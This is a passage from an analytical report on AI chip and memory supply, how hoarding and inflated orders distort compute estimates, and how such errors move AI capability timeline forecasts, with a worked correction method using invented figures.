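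A slowdown in memory purchases would not necessarily mean that AI demand had fallen. Between July and October, NVIDIA used about $29 billion of goods and its commitments still rose by $111 billion, so it must have signed roughly $140 billion of new contracts. If it stopped lengthening its contracts and its costs grew by 15 percent in the next quarter, it would sign about $92 billion of new contracts. That would be a third less even as its sales grew, and suppliers could easily mistake the drop for the start of a slump.

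Makers of consumer devices may also buy less memory because AI companies have driven up the price. NVIDIA said expensive memory and systems had slowed consumer PC sales, and in June Wei expected PC makers to use fewer memory chips and lower their specifications. If PC makers buy less memory, more could be left for AI, so a forecaster needs to know which buyers have cut back.

Finished chips can also sit unused until a data center has power. On the July call, an analyst asked Wei how TSMC avoided making chips that would end up in storage. Wei said TSMC checked the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers. According to Zhang, by October the company had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American data centers and said the feedback was good.

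These inspections are useful evidence, but TSMC has not published how many chips are waiting. Because the compute stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, if the average wait lengthened by three months, compute in use would be about 20 percent lower at any given date than otherwise, even though factories had made the same number of chips.

| Practice | World's chip output | Compute in use | Who benefits |
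|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving parts early | Unchanged if all the parts find a use, otherwise lower for a time | Follows output | The designer that reserved them |
| Stockpiling memory | Lower now, higher later | Follows output | The company holding the memory |
| Holding chips without power | Unchanged | Lower until the site is ready | Operators with powered sites |
| Holding chips for a restricted market, like NVIDIA's H200s | Unchanged | Lower until someone buys and installs them | Buyers elsewhere |

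Only the first two practices change how many chips the world makes, and stockpiling does so mostly by shifting production from one period to another. A forecast for a single company or country needs a much larger allowance for hoarding than a global forecast.

### Who is paying for the chips

The customer forecasts Kress described in August implied that NVIDIA's business would double in a year. But the capital spending she cited for the five largest cloud companies was due to rise by a little over 60 percent in 2027. For these companies to double their purchases from NVIDIA within those budgets, NVIDIA's share of their spending would have to rise by almost a quarter.

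That could happen if they bought fewer chips from its rivals or spent less on buildings. NVIDIA also has other customers, whose purchases may grow faster. But the gap is a reason to suspect that some customers asked for more chips than they could afford. NVIDIA's forecast at the time was for 70 percent growth, which was closer to the increase in their budgets.

In the quarter to July, NVIDIA made 45 percent of its data center revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies, other businesses and governments, up from 41 percent a year earlier. NVIDIA counts the largest cloud companies separately, but it said they also rent chips from the smaller AI clouds. A forecaster who adds a large company's rental commitments to the smaller cloud's chip purchases may count the same compute twice.

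NVIDIA helps finance some of this demand. It wrote that many AI clouds and model makers were "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". As of July, it had committed $25 billion to equity investments, including in model makers and companies that finance infrastructure, and $29 billion to renting cloud computing for its own research and development. It had also promised $36 billion under agreements with AI clouds that buy its systems, starting in fiscal 2028.

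Of these sums, only $21 billion was due in the six months to January 2027, about 9 percent of NVIDIA's likely revenue for the period. Even if the recipients spent all of it on NVIDIA chips, more than 90 percent of that revenue would still come from other sources. But investment from NVIDIA may also help a customer borrow from others, so it could increase orders by more than the amount invested.

In August 2026, NVIDIA agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations related to the land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts of data centers in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. NVIDIA expects each generation of its equipment at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. The guarantees take effect in stages starting in fiscal 2029, so they did not inflate NVIDIA's sales in 2026, but they make the site's future orders depend partly on NVIDIA's willingness to take on OpenAI's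 risk.

NVIDIA's average time to collect payment also rose, from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July, because it gave some large customers with good credit more time to pay under agreements that run for several quarters. The customers had already received the goods, so these were not phantom orders. But later payment makes it cheaper to order early, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers generally prepay for scarce chips.

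Borrowing by customers creates a similar risk. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. If lenders became more cautious, orders could fall even while AI use was still growing. Chips already installed would keep running, so lower orders would slow the growth of compute before they reduced the amount available.

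### Two readings of the boom

Gad Allon, who writes about supply chains, describes both readings in *AI's Great Infrastructure Boom*. One is that companies have overreacted to a shortage. In this reading, ChatGPT caused a sudden jump in demand in late 2022, and buyers rushed to order chips, some in bulk to keep them from rivals. New supply took a year or more to arrive, which made the shortage seem worse and encouraged more orders. Data centers and electricity connections took even longer, and a customer without power may cancel its chip orders.

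Allon draws on a 2025 analysis by Jan Fransoo and colleagues for this reading. They simulated the AI supply chain and found large swings in orders and deliveries. They expected overcapacity and unstable prices by 2025, and a bumpy three or four years for the industry. The overcapacity had not appeared at TSMC by late 2026. This is evidence against their timing but not necessarily against the mechanism, since longer delays and stronger growth could have postponed the surplus.

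The other reading is that AI is at the start of decades of growth, so any surplus will soon be used. Allon gives several reasons the swings might be milder than in past booms. The largest cloud companies have enough cash to survive a few years of low returns. Only a few companies can afford to build on this scale, so they may notice each other's plans and avoid the worst excesses. They can also rent spare chips to many customers.

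The argument about cash has weakened since NVIDIA began guaranteeing leases and giving customers more time to pay. The argument about having only a few builders is also doubtful, because those companies are competing and each may plan to win the same customers. Renting out spare chips is a better safeguard for compute in use, but it does less to protect chip orders, because a cloud company that uses its existing chips more fully needs fewer new ones.

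Allon concludes that both readings are partly right and expects repeated surpluses around a rising trend. Wei's comments in July also fit a mixture of the two. He said he believed every customer was telling the truth, but that their combined forecasts were "not a truth". Each customer may honestly expect to win a large share of the market, but they can't all be right. Solectron was in the same position in 2000, but kept producing because its customers had promised to pay.

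TSMC says it estimates demand itself instead of adding up customers' requests. According to Park, it said in October that it had considered cloud companies' spending, finances, data center construction and power, and still estimated that demand exceeded supply. This is better evidence than customers' forecasts, because TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built factories nobody needed. These checks can show whether a data center will be ready for chips in 2027, but not whether people will pay enough for AI services in 2029 to keep it full.

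TSMC has also been uncertain about how the shortage will develop. Park reports that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026), an account of the same call, reports that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. In June he had expected supply and demand to balance eventually.

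On November 23, Hou again said that the industry's growth was unchanged, and DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported that advanced capacity was still short. He was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy, so a reassuring statement was to be expected. TSMC's October decision to add another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan is stronger evidence because the company has to pay for the fab, which is due to start production in the first half of 2028.

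The evidence favors a real shortage of chips through 2027. Customers could need somewhat less than they have requested, and factories would still sell everything they made. Overbuilding is a more serious risk for 2028 and later, and binding contracts don't remove it. Suppliers are using 2026 demand to plan factories that have yet to open, and NVIDIA has signed contracts for memory it won't need for years.

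### Signs that would separate the two readings

| Observation | If orders are inflated | If demand exceeds supply | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | Fall quickly, even for the newest chips | Hold up, even for older chips | NVIDIA described its chips in the cloud as fully used in August |
| Cancellations | Rise as deliveries improve, with few buyers to take over the orders | Other buyers quickly take any canceled chips | TSMC saw no sign of slowing demand in October |
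| Inventory days | Rise at several companies at once | Stay steady or fall | TSMC fell from 87 to 82 in the third quarter; NVIDIA rose from 115 to 119 in the quarter to July |
| Delivery times | Shorten suddenly, before much new capacity opens | Shorten gradually as factories open | TSMC said in October that equipment was still scarce |
| Idle chips | Accumulate even where power is available | Wait mainly for power or installation | TSMC reported good progress at American data centers |

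Rental prices are probably the most useful of these for judging current demand, because a customer who rents a chip by the hour has little reason to hoard it. But prices for older chips tend to fall as better ones arrive, so a forecaster should compare prices per unit of computation and expect some decline even in a healthy market. Long rental contracts can also hide a fall in demand until they come up for renewal.

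Cancellations are harder to interpret, because a company that cancels when its data center is late may still need the chips, and one that cancels an old model may be ordering a newer one. In a shortage, another customer should take the canceled order at close to the original price. If the supplier has to offer a large discount or cut production, the original orders probably exceeded real demand.

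Inventory figures can overstate or understate a surplus. TSMC's inventory rose to 87 days in the second quarter, which the company attributed to the start of 2-nanometer production, not to weak sales. The number fell in the next quarter as TSMC shipped more wafers. Chips may also be piling up at server makers or data centers after NVIDIA has recorded them as sold. Inventory rising at NVIDIA, its server makers and its memory suppliers together would be much stronger evidence of a surplus than a rise at NVIDIA alone.

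Long delivery times don't show whether orders are real, because phantom orders lengthen a waiting list just as real ones do. How the waiting list shrinks is more informative. TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly by 2027, as TSMC expands CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent and other companies take some of the work. A slight easing then would be consistent with that expansion, but if the shortage ended suddenly before the new capacity opened, that would suggest many of the orders had not been real.

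## How far an error in compute supply moves an AI timeline

If a forecaster overestimates the world's AI compute by 30 percent, their predicted date for AI reaching a given capability will usually be a few months too early. Overestimating how fast compute is growing can make that date years too early. A distorted supply figure can cause either error, depending on how the forecaster uses it.

### Errors in level and errors in growth

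Suppose a capability requires a certain amount of compute, and compute grows by a constant factor each year. Then:

years until the target = ln(target ÷ current compute) ÷ ln(annual growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the forecaster's figure for current compute is too high, the capability arrives later than forecast by:

delay = ln(error factor) ÷ ln(annual growth)

For compute overstated by 30 percent and growing 2.2x a year, the delay is ln(1.3) ÷ ln(2.2), or 0.33 years, which is four months.

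| Annual growth in compute | Delay if compute is overstated by 30% | Delay if compute is overstated twofold | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 4 months | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.5x | 8 months | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 1.25x | 14 months | 37 months | 10.3 years |

The same error in the estimated level of compute moves the date further when growth is slow, because compute takes longer to make up the difference. If installation delays make every chip start running three months later, the date moves by three months at any growth rate.

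The last column shows the effect of an error in the growth rate. A forecaster who assumes growth of 2.2x a year when the true rate is 1.5x will predict a tenfold increase 2.8 years too early.

A temporary surge in supply can make forecasters overestimate either current compute or its growth rate, and mistaking the surge for a lasting trend causes the larger error. Say compute in use rose from 100 to 150 units last year and will keep growing 1.5x a year, but hoarding made the current total look like 195. Compute in use will reach 1,500 units in 5.7 years. A forecaster who applies the usual 1.5x to the inflated 195 will expect it in 5.0 years, eight months too early. One who takes last year's apparent growth of 1.95x as the new trend will expect it in 3.1 years, 2.6 years too early.

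In August 2026, NVIDIA's customers forecast a doubling, but supply allowed 70 percent growth. This gap is a milder case. If a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year, compute would grow 2.6x a year under the forecast and 2.2x under the supply limit. The difference moves a timeline by at most two and a half months if it is a one-time error in the level of compute, or by about six months for every tenfold increase in compute if the error in growth persists.

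### Whether algorithms slow down with compute

These formulas leave out algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less compute. Forecasters often multiply training compute by an estimate of this progress and call the product effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2x to 37x.

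The effect of slower compute growth depends on whether algorithmic progress slows as well:

| Annual growth in compute | Annual progress in algorithms | Time for a 100-fold increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 3.5x | 2.3 years |
| 1.5x | 3.5x | 2.8 years |
| 1.5x | 1.9x, slowing in proportion to compute | 4.4 years |

The slowdown costs half a year if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and about two years if they slow in proportion.

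Whitfill and colleagues forecast the time horizon of AI agents, assuming that its growth slows in proportion to any slowdown in compute growth. The time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR, is the length of software task an agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent, where length is how long the task takes a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

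In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. Over time, algorithmic progress then settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If experiments and training runs keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, the result is:

growth in time horizon = constant × growth in research compute

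Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Both rates are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the constant relating the two rates from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025.

A test of part of the forecasting model used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope between log compute and log time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. This supports the assumed link between compute and capability, although the gains seemed to level off at the top. The test can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, because the algorithms in each family were the same.

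The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025. It assumes that computation per dollar will keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 will match that of 2029 to 2030. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

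Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 slips by one year and a milestone due in 2032 slips by four. Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues included diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

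The size of these delays depends most on the assumption that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research without needing more hardware. If the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth slows time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But that calculation used OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6x a year, and AI could increase research labor much faster.

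Under the same formula, if AI raised effective research labor tenfold a year while compute growth fell from 4x to 2x, progress would be about 12 percent faster than with human researchers alone and compute growing 4x. The example is generous to AI, since automated researchers also need compute to run. Still, it shows that a chip slowdown could have little effect, or that other changes could hide its effect completely. METR's *Notes* page lists a July 2026 piece by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on the case the earlier model excluded, in which AI research may accelerate itself.

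### What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project's model also uses effective compute. It estimates how much is needed for a milestone such as Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then projects the growth of compute and algorithms to estimate when that milestone will be reached. Slower chip supply would delay that date, but the project revised its forecasts in 2026 mainly for other reasons.

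*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and had lowered the time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one. Chip supply was not among the reasons listed.

The faster doubling is also hard to reconcile with the model by Whitfill and colleagues. If the time horizon grows strictly in proportion to compute, shortening its doubling time from seven months to four would require compute growth to rise from 4x a year to about 11x, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew around 4x in both 2024 and 2025. Better training methods probably account for much of the difference.

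By August, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to rely on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

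This simple version has no separate input for compute, and its result depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward by six months, more than a 30 percent error in compute would move it at 2.2x growth. The full model does include compute, but Halstead noted that its input data was from the previous December and that expectations for AI capital spending had since risen. NVIDIA's supply commitments had grown more than fivefold in the nine months to July, while the project had moved its dates only slightly earlier since its previous update.

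The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. With such a system, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given such a system a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

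In February, the AI Futures Project still expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold back progress, leaving aside AI's contribution to research. By November, its estimate of that contribution affected its forecast dates far more than plausible errors in chip supply did.

That estimate may be too high. The blogger nostalgebraist argues on a running page of short posts, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have gained from the same training methods a year later. If so, the acceleration is less likely to feed on itself, and the November dates are probably too early. But this explanation also attributes the change to training methods, and neither explanation requires a jump in chip supply.

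### Pretraining loss as a test

Pretraining loss data offer a more direct test of forecasts that tie progress closely to hardware. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026), reports the company's pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

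In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Chip supply did not accelerate nearly that much. If each doubling of compute lowered the loss by the same amount, hardware alone could explain the change only if OpenAI's compute growth had risen from 4x a year to more than 10,000x a year.

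The relationship was also weak before the break. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models became more capable mainly through later training, especially in reasoning. A forecaster with perfect figures for OpenAI's chips would have expected too much improvement in loss before 2026 and too little in 2026.

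Hardware may have contributed to the break after a delay. The pseudonymous commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it already had. On this account, the sevenfold figure compares a period of catching up with a period of stalled progress. Averaged over the period from 2022 to late 2026, the loss fell only about twice as fast as before the break. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting sevenfold acceleration, so forecasters should be as careful about extending the 2026 trend in loss as about extending a surge in chip orders.

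The measurements also have limits. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports that two broader capability indices do not show the same break. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

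Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that developers could build a superhuman AI researcher by further training existing pretrained models, without a larger pretraining run. If so, a delay in chips for the next large pretraining run would matter less, though the further training would also need compute.

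### World supply and the leading laboratories

Forecasters also need to know how much of the world's compute goes to the laboratories that build the most capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates this from disclosures about electrical power and reports of cloud spending. The table compares those estimates with the world total, in H100e:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
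|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, estimated from power | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5x |
| OpenAI, estimated from spending | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 3.2x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | Over 1 million | About 5x or more |
| World, all AI chips sold | About 7 million | About 20 million | About 3x |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute both seem to have grown faster than the world total, but by how much is uncertain. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate for OpenAI because the company disclosed its power capacity directly. The spending-based estimate would put OpenAI's growth only slightly above the world's. Anthropic's two figures come from different methods, and the later one relies on a memo by OpenAI, its rival. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute grew only 2.7x, from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, though much of the growth may have come late in the year.

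A laboratory's compute grows by the growth in the world total multiplied by the growth in the laboratory's share of it. If the world's compute triples in a year and the laboratory's share rises by a third, its compute quadruples. If world growth then slows to 2.2x a year and the share keeps rising by a third a year, the laboratory's compute still grows 2.9x a year. At those rates, the laboratory's compute would increase tenfold in 2.1 years, and the world's in 2.9 years.

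A laboratory can therefore increase its share of compute while the industry slows, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Starting from 20 percent and growing a third faster than the world, they would use about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. If world growth fell more sharply, to 1.5x a year, and both companies kept growing 4x, they would need all of the world's AI compute within about 20 months.

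A rising share is also weaker evidence of faster research than it appears, because these estimates include the compute that serves users. If a laboratory doubles its compute but uses all the increase to answer customers' requests, it has no more for experiments and training. For this reason, the model by Whitfill and colleagues counts only research compute.

Once the leading laboratories can't increase their share of the world's compute much further, their compute growth will follow world supply growth more closely. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up 4x growth at that point would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. An error in estimating world supply growth could therefore affect forecasts for 2030 more than those for 2027, when a laboratory can still outbid other users for chips.

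## How forecasters can correct for these distortions

Forecasters can't remove every distortion from supply figures, but they can keep a temporary one from becoming an error in the growth rate, where it does most damage to a timeline. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Start from chips shipped, not from orders or announced spending.
2. Subtract growth in stored chips and in chips awaiting power, to estimate how much compute came into use.
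3. For the next one to two years, limit growth to what the scarcest of packaging, memory and logic allows.
4. Discount orders according to how binding they are and how reliable the buyer has been.
5. For later years, replace the single trend with weighted scenarios that include a pause and a late surge of capacity.
6. Change the weights when the warning signs change.

The example that runs through the next three parts uses invented numbers.

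### From chips shipped to compute in use

Chip shipments are a better starting point than orders or spending plans. Buyers may order more chips than they need during a shortage, but the excess orders can't raise shipments from a factory already running at capacity. Spending plans include land and buildings as well as chips. Because shipped chips may still be in a warehouse or in a data center without power, forecasters can then subtract the growth in the number of these idle chips from shipments.

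| Millions of H100e (invented) | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 11 | 25 |
| Growth in chips stored by server makers and buyers | 0.5 | 3 |
| Growth in chips awaiting power | 0.5 | 2 |
| Newly put to use | 10 | 20 |

Shipments grew 2.27x, but the compute newly put to use grew only 2.0x. The amount added each year rises tenfold in 2.8 years at the first rate and in 3.3 years at the second, so the correction delays the tenfold increase by six months.

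The six-month shift depends on growth staying at 2.0x, which one year of data can't establish. Compute put to use grew more slowly than shipments because the share of new chips left waiting rose from 9 to 20 percent. If that share stays at 20 percent, compute put to use will again grow as fast as shipments, and the date will move by only two months. A forecaster therefore needs a separate reason to expect slower growth, and in this example the third step provides one.

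Companies rarely publish how many chips are waiting to be used, so forecasters can use a rougher method and assume a delay between sale and use. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for NVIDIA's chips, with a middle estimate of one quarter. If compute sold is growing 2.5x a year, those delays would mean that between 63 and 89 percent of it is running. A constant delay lowers the estimated level of compute in use but doesn't change its growth rate, which falls only if the delay lengthens.

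Forecasters can check compute estimates against disclosed electrical power, but only roughly. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The interval extends more than a quarter from the estimate in either direction, while the correction in the example is only 12 percent of the latest year's growth factor. Some errors, such as misunderstanding what the company counts as power, would affect both years equally and cancel out of the growth rate. Even so, a forecaster with data this rough should treat 2.0x and 2.27x as two plausible values.

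### The next one to two years

The machines that will make most of the next year's chips are already in place or on order, so component supply limits how fast AI compute can grow. For each component, the limit is the growth in the supply available to AI chips, multiplied by the growth in computing power per unit of that component.

| Component (invented figures) | Supply available to AI | Compute per unit | Limit on growth |
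|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 1.6x | 1.4x | 2.2x |
| Memory | 1.5x | 1.35x | 2.0x |
| Logic | 1.8x | 1.3x | 2.3x |

Memory is the scarcest input, so shipments can rise from 25 million to at most about 50 million H100e. Averaging the three limits would overstate shipments, because spare packaging can't replace missing memory.

The first column should measure supply to AI chips, which can grow much faster than the component's whole market. The high-bandwidth memory market grew 1.9-fold in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers' spending on it grew 2.6-fold, because their share rose from about 66 to 90 percent. Their share had reached 97 percent by the last quarter, so it can add little more growth. A low share doesn't prove that the remaining capacity is idle. Epoch AI warns that the part it can't assign to the four designers also includes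 other companies' use, suppliers' stocks, and errors in its own estimates.

Orders matter in this period only if they fall below the limit. Suppose buyers have ordered 80 million H100e for the coming year.

| Type of order (invented figures) | Ordered, millions | Share expected to become purchases | Expected purchases, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Binding, not prepaid | 30 | 90% | 27 |
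| Cancellable | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Total | 80 | | 64 |

The 60 percent figure falls between the 53 and 70 percent conversion rates in the two studies of chipmaking equipment. The other two percentages are guesses, since neither study covered prepaid orders or tracked binding orders for years. Expected purchases of 64 million exceed the limit of 50 million, so the forecast is 50 million. Even if customers cancelled every order they could, the remaining 46 million would be only 8 percent below the limit. If a fifth of the year's chips again wait for power or sit in storage, compute newly put to use will be 40 million, twice the latest year's figure.

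A buyer's record can refine the discount, but a short record shouldn't entirely replace the general rate. One simple method is to count the general rate as if it were ten past orders. If the general rate is 60 percent, a buyer that went through with 18 of its last 20 cancellable orders would get (6 + 18) ÷ 30, or 80 percent, while one that went through with 6 of 20 would get 40 percent.

Knowing what an order is for also helps predict whether it will go through. Terwiesch and colleagues built a statistical model that correctly predicted whether a soft order would become firm more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always predicting a purchase. Their coefficients imply that the odds of cancellation were about three quarters lower for tools going to a development fab, where the chipmaker tries out new processes, and roughly twice as high for tools going to a fab outside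 the United States. For AI chips, a similar clue might be whether the buyer already has a site with power, although nobody has measured how much that changes the odds.

### Scenarios for later years

More than two years ahead, a forecaster no longer knows which factories will be running or whether buyers will want all their output. A single trend leaves out both uncertainties. In the example, growth of 2.0x a year gives a tenfold rise in 3.3 years. A forecaster could add a 30 percent chance that, one year into the forecast, annual additions stay flat for 18 months before growth resumes at 2.0x.

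With growth fixed at 2.0x a year, a tenfold rise takes 3.3 years without a pause and 4.8 years with one. The possibility of a pause raises the average to 3.8 years, but the median stays at 3.3 because a pause is less likely than not. Real growth rates are uncertain too. The next table therefore uses a bell curve for the time to a tenfold rise without a pause, centered on 3.3 years with a standard deviation of half a year. This is equivalent to an 80 percent chance that growth is between 1.8x and 2.4x a year.

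| Years until additions rise tenfold (invented) | No pause possible | 30% chance of a pause | 56% chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of arriving by | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Median | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 90% chance of arriving by | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The 30 percent chance of a pause moves the median by about three months, the average by five and the late end of the range by 13. Readers who see only the median could hardly tell that the forecaster had considered a pause, so the forecaster should publish the range too.

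The 30 percent figure is invented, but past cycles give a rough comparison. If integrated circuit shipments fall in about one year in eight, the chance of at least one fall in two years is 23 percent. A pause in AI chip growth is more likely than a fall because it is a milder event, though strong demand for AI reduces the chance.

When growth in additions pauses, data centers keep installing chips at the earlier rate, so total compute continues to rise. If compute had been growing steadily at 2.0x, the total in use would reach ten times its starting level about 14 months late, rather than 18. The shorter delay is the relevant one for an AI timeline that depends on total compute.

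Factories started during the boom may also open after the pause, when buyers return. If additions grow 3x in the first year after the pause and 2.0x from then on, the tenfold rise comes after 4.2 years instead of 4.8, recovering seven of the 18 lost months. Forecasters who include a pause but leave out the capacity still under construction will set the late end of their range too late.

Warning signs, such as inventories rising at several companies at once, should change the weights in proportion to how much more often they appear before a pause than at other times. Suppose a sign is three times as likely to appear before a pause as at other times. The odds of a pause then rise from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of 56 percent, and the last column of the table applies. The median moves by eight months, far more than it did when the forecaster first added the pause. A second sign with the same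 cause, such as a fall in memory prices due to those inventories, adds little evidence, so it should not triple the odds again.

### How the correction can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to correct twice for the same chips. Shipment figures already exclude chips in NVIDIA's own warehouse, so forecasters should subtract only chips that have shipped but are still waiting to be used, such as those in a server maker's warehouse. If the chip designers' own stock grew by 2 million H100e in the latest year and a forecaster subtracted that as well, the estimate of compute put to use would be 18 million H100e instead of 20 million. Growth would appear to be 1.8x instead of 2x, and the forecast would place a tenfold rise seven months too late. Forecasters also correct twice if they apply a delay and subtract waiting chips, because the delay already accounts for those chips.

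Epoch AI had to avoid counting some AMD chips twice. It left out chips that were unfinished at the end of 2025 because many of them appeared in the following quarter's shipments. AMD had also written down a batch of chips that export rules stopped it from selling, then sold some of them late in the year. Epoch AI counted the whole batch when AMD made it and excluded the later sales.

Treating hoarded chips as lost supply makes a forecast too low in later years. In the example, 6 million H100e piled up over two years. If enough power becomes available to use all of them along with the next 50 million shipped, additions will reach 56 million, or 2.8 times the latest year's figure. A forecaster who extended the 2.0x growth rate would expect only 40 million.

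Some forecasters will also discount orders when capacity is the real limit. Buyers in the example want 64 million, which is 80 percent of their orders, but factories can make only 50 million. Taking 80 percent of factory output would give 40 million, which is too low because buyers would take all 50 million. Discounting TSMC's packaging orders of 2023 would probably have led to this error. Forecasters should discount the orders first and then use the lower of that figure and capacity, which here is 50 million.

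Suppliers' plans may also be too cautious, and data from 2025 allow a small test of this. Dean had growth figures of 1.6x for both packaging and memory, and expected chips to improve by 1.35x. A strict limit based on those figures would have capped 2025 sales at 2.16 times the 5.3 million H100e sold in 2024, or 11.4 million. Actual sales were 13 million to 14 million, so the limit would have been 12 to 19 percent too low. Extending the long-run growth rate of 3.3x would have given 17.5 million, 25 to 35 percent too high, even though that rate was calculated using later data.

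Forecasters should therefore treat the limit as a range based on how suppliers have done against past plans. Average packaging capacity grew about 2.1x in 2025 against a plan of 1.6x, but in 2026 it seems to have grown roughly as planned. If the memory makers in the example alone beat their plans by as much as TSMC did in 2025, packaging would become the scarcest component and limit growth to 2.2x. If packaging and logic suppliers did so too, growth could reach 2.6x and the tenfold rise would take 2.4 years. This upward correction would be larger than the downward one for waiting chips, so a forecaster who makes every downward correction but ignores this one may do worse than one who makes no corrections.

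### Recovering demand from sales

The procedure uses shipments to measure supply. For the years after capacity catches up, a forecaster also needs to know demand. Retailers and airlines have long had to estimate demand from sales. When a product sells out, the seller knows only that demand was at least as large as sales, and statisticians call such data censored. Guo et al. (2012) reviewed more than 130 references on this problem in revenue management, where an airline needs to know how many people wanted a seat on a full flight.

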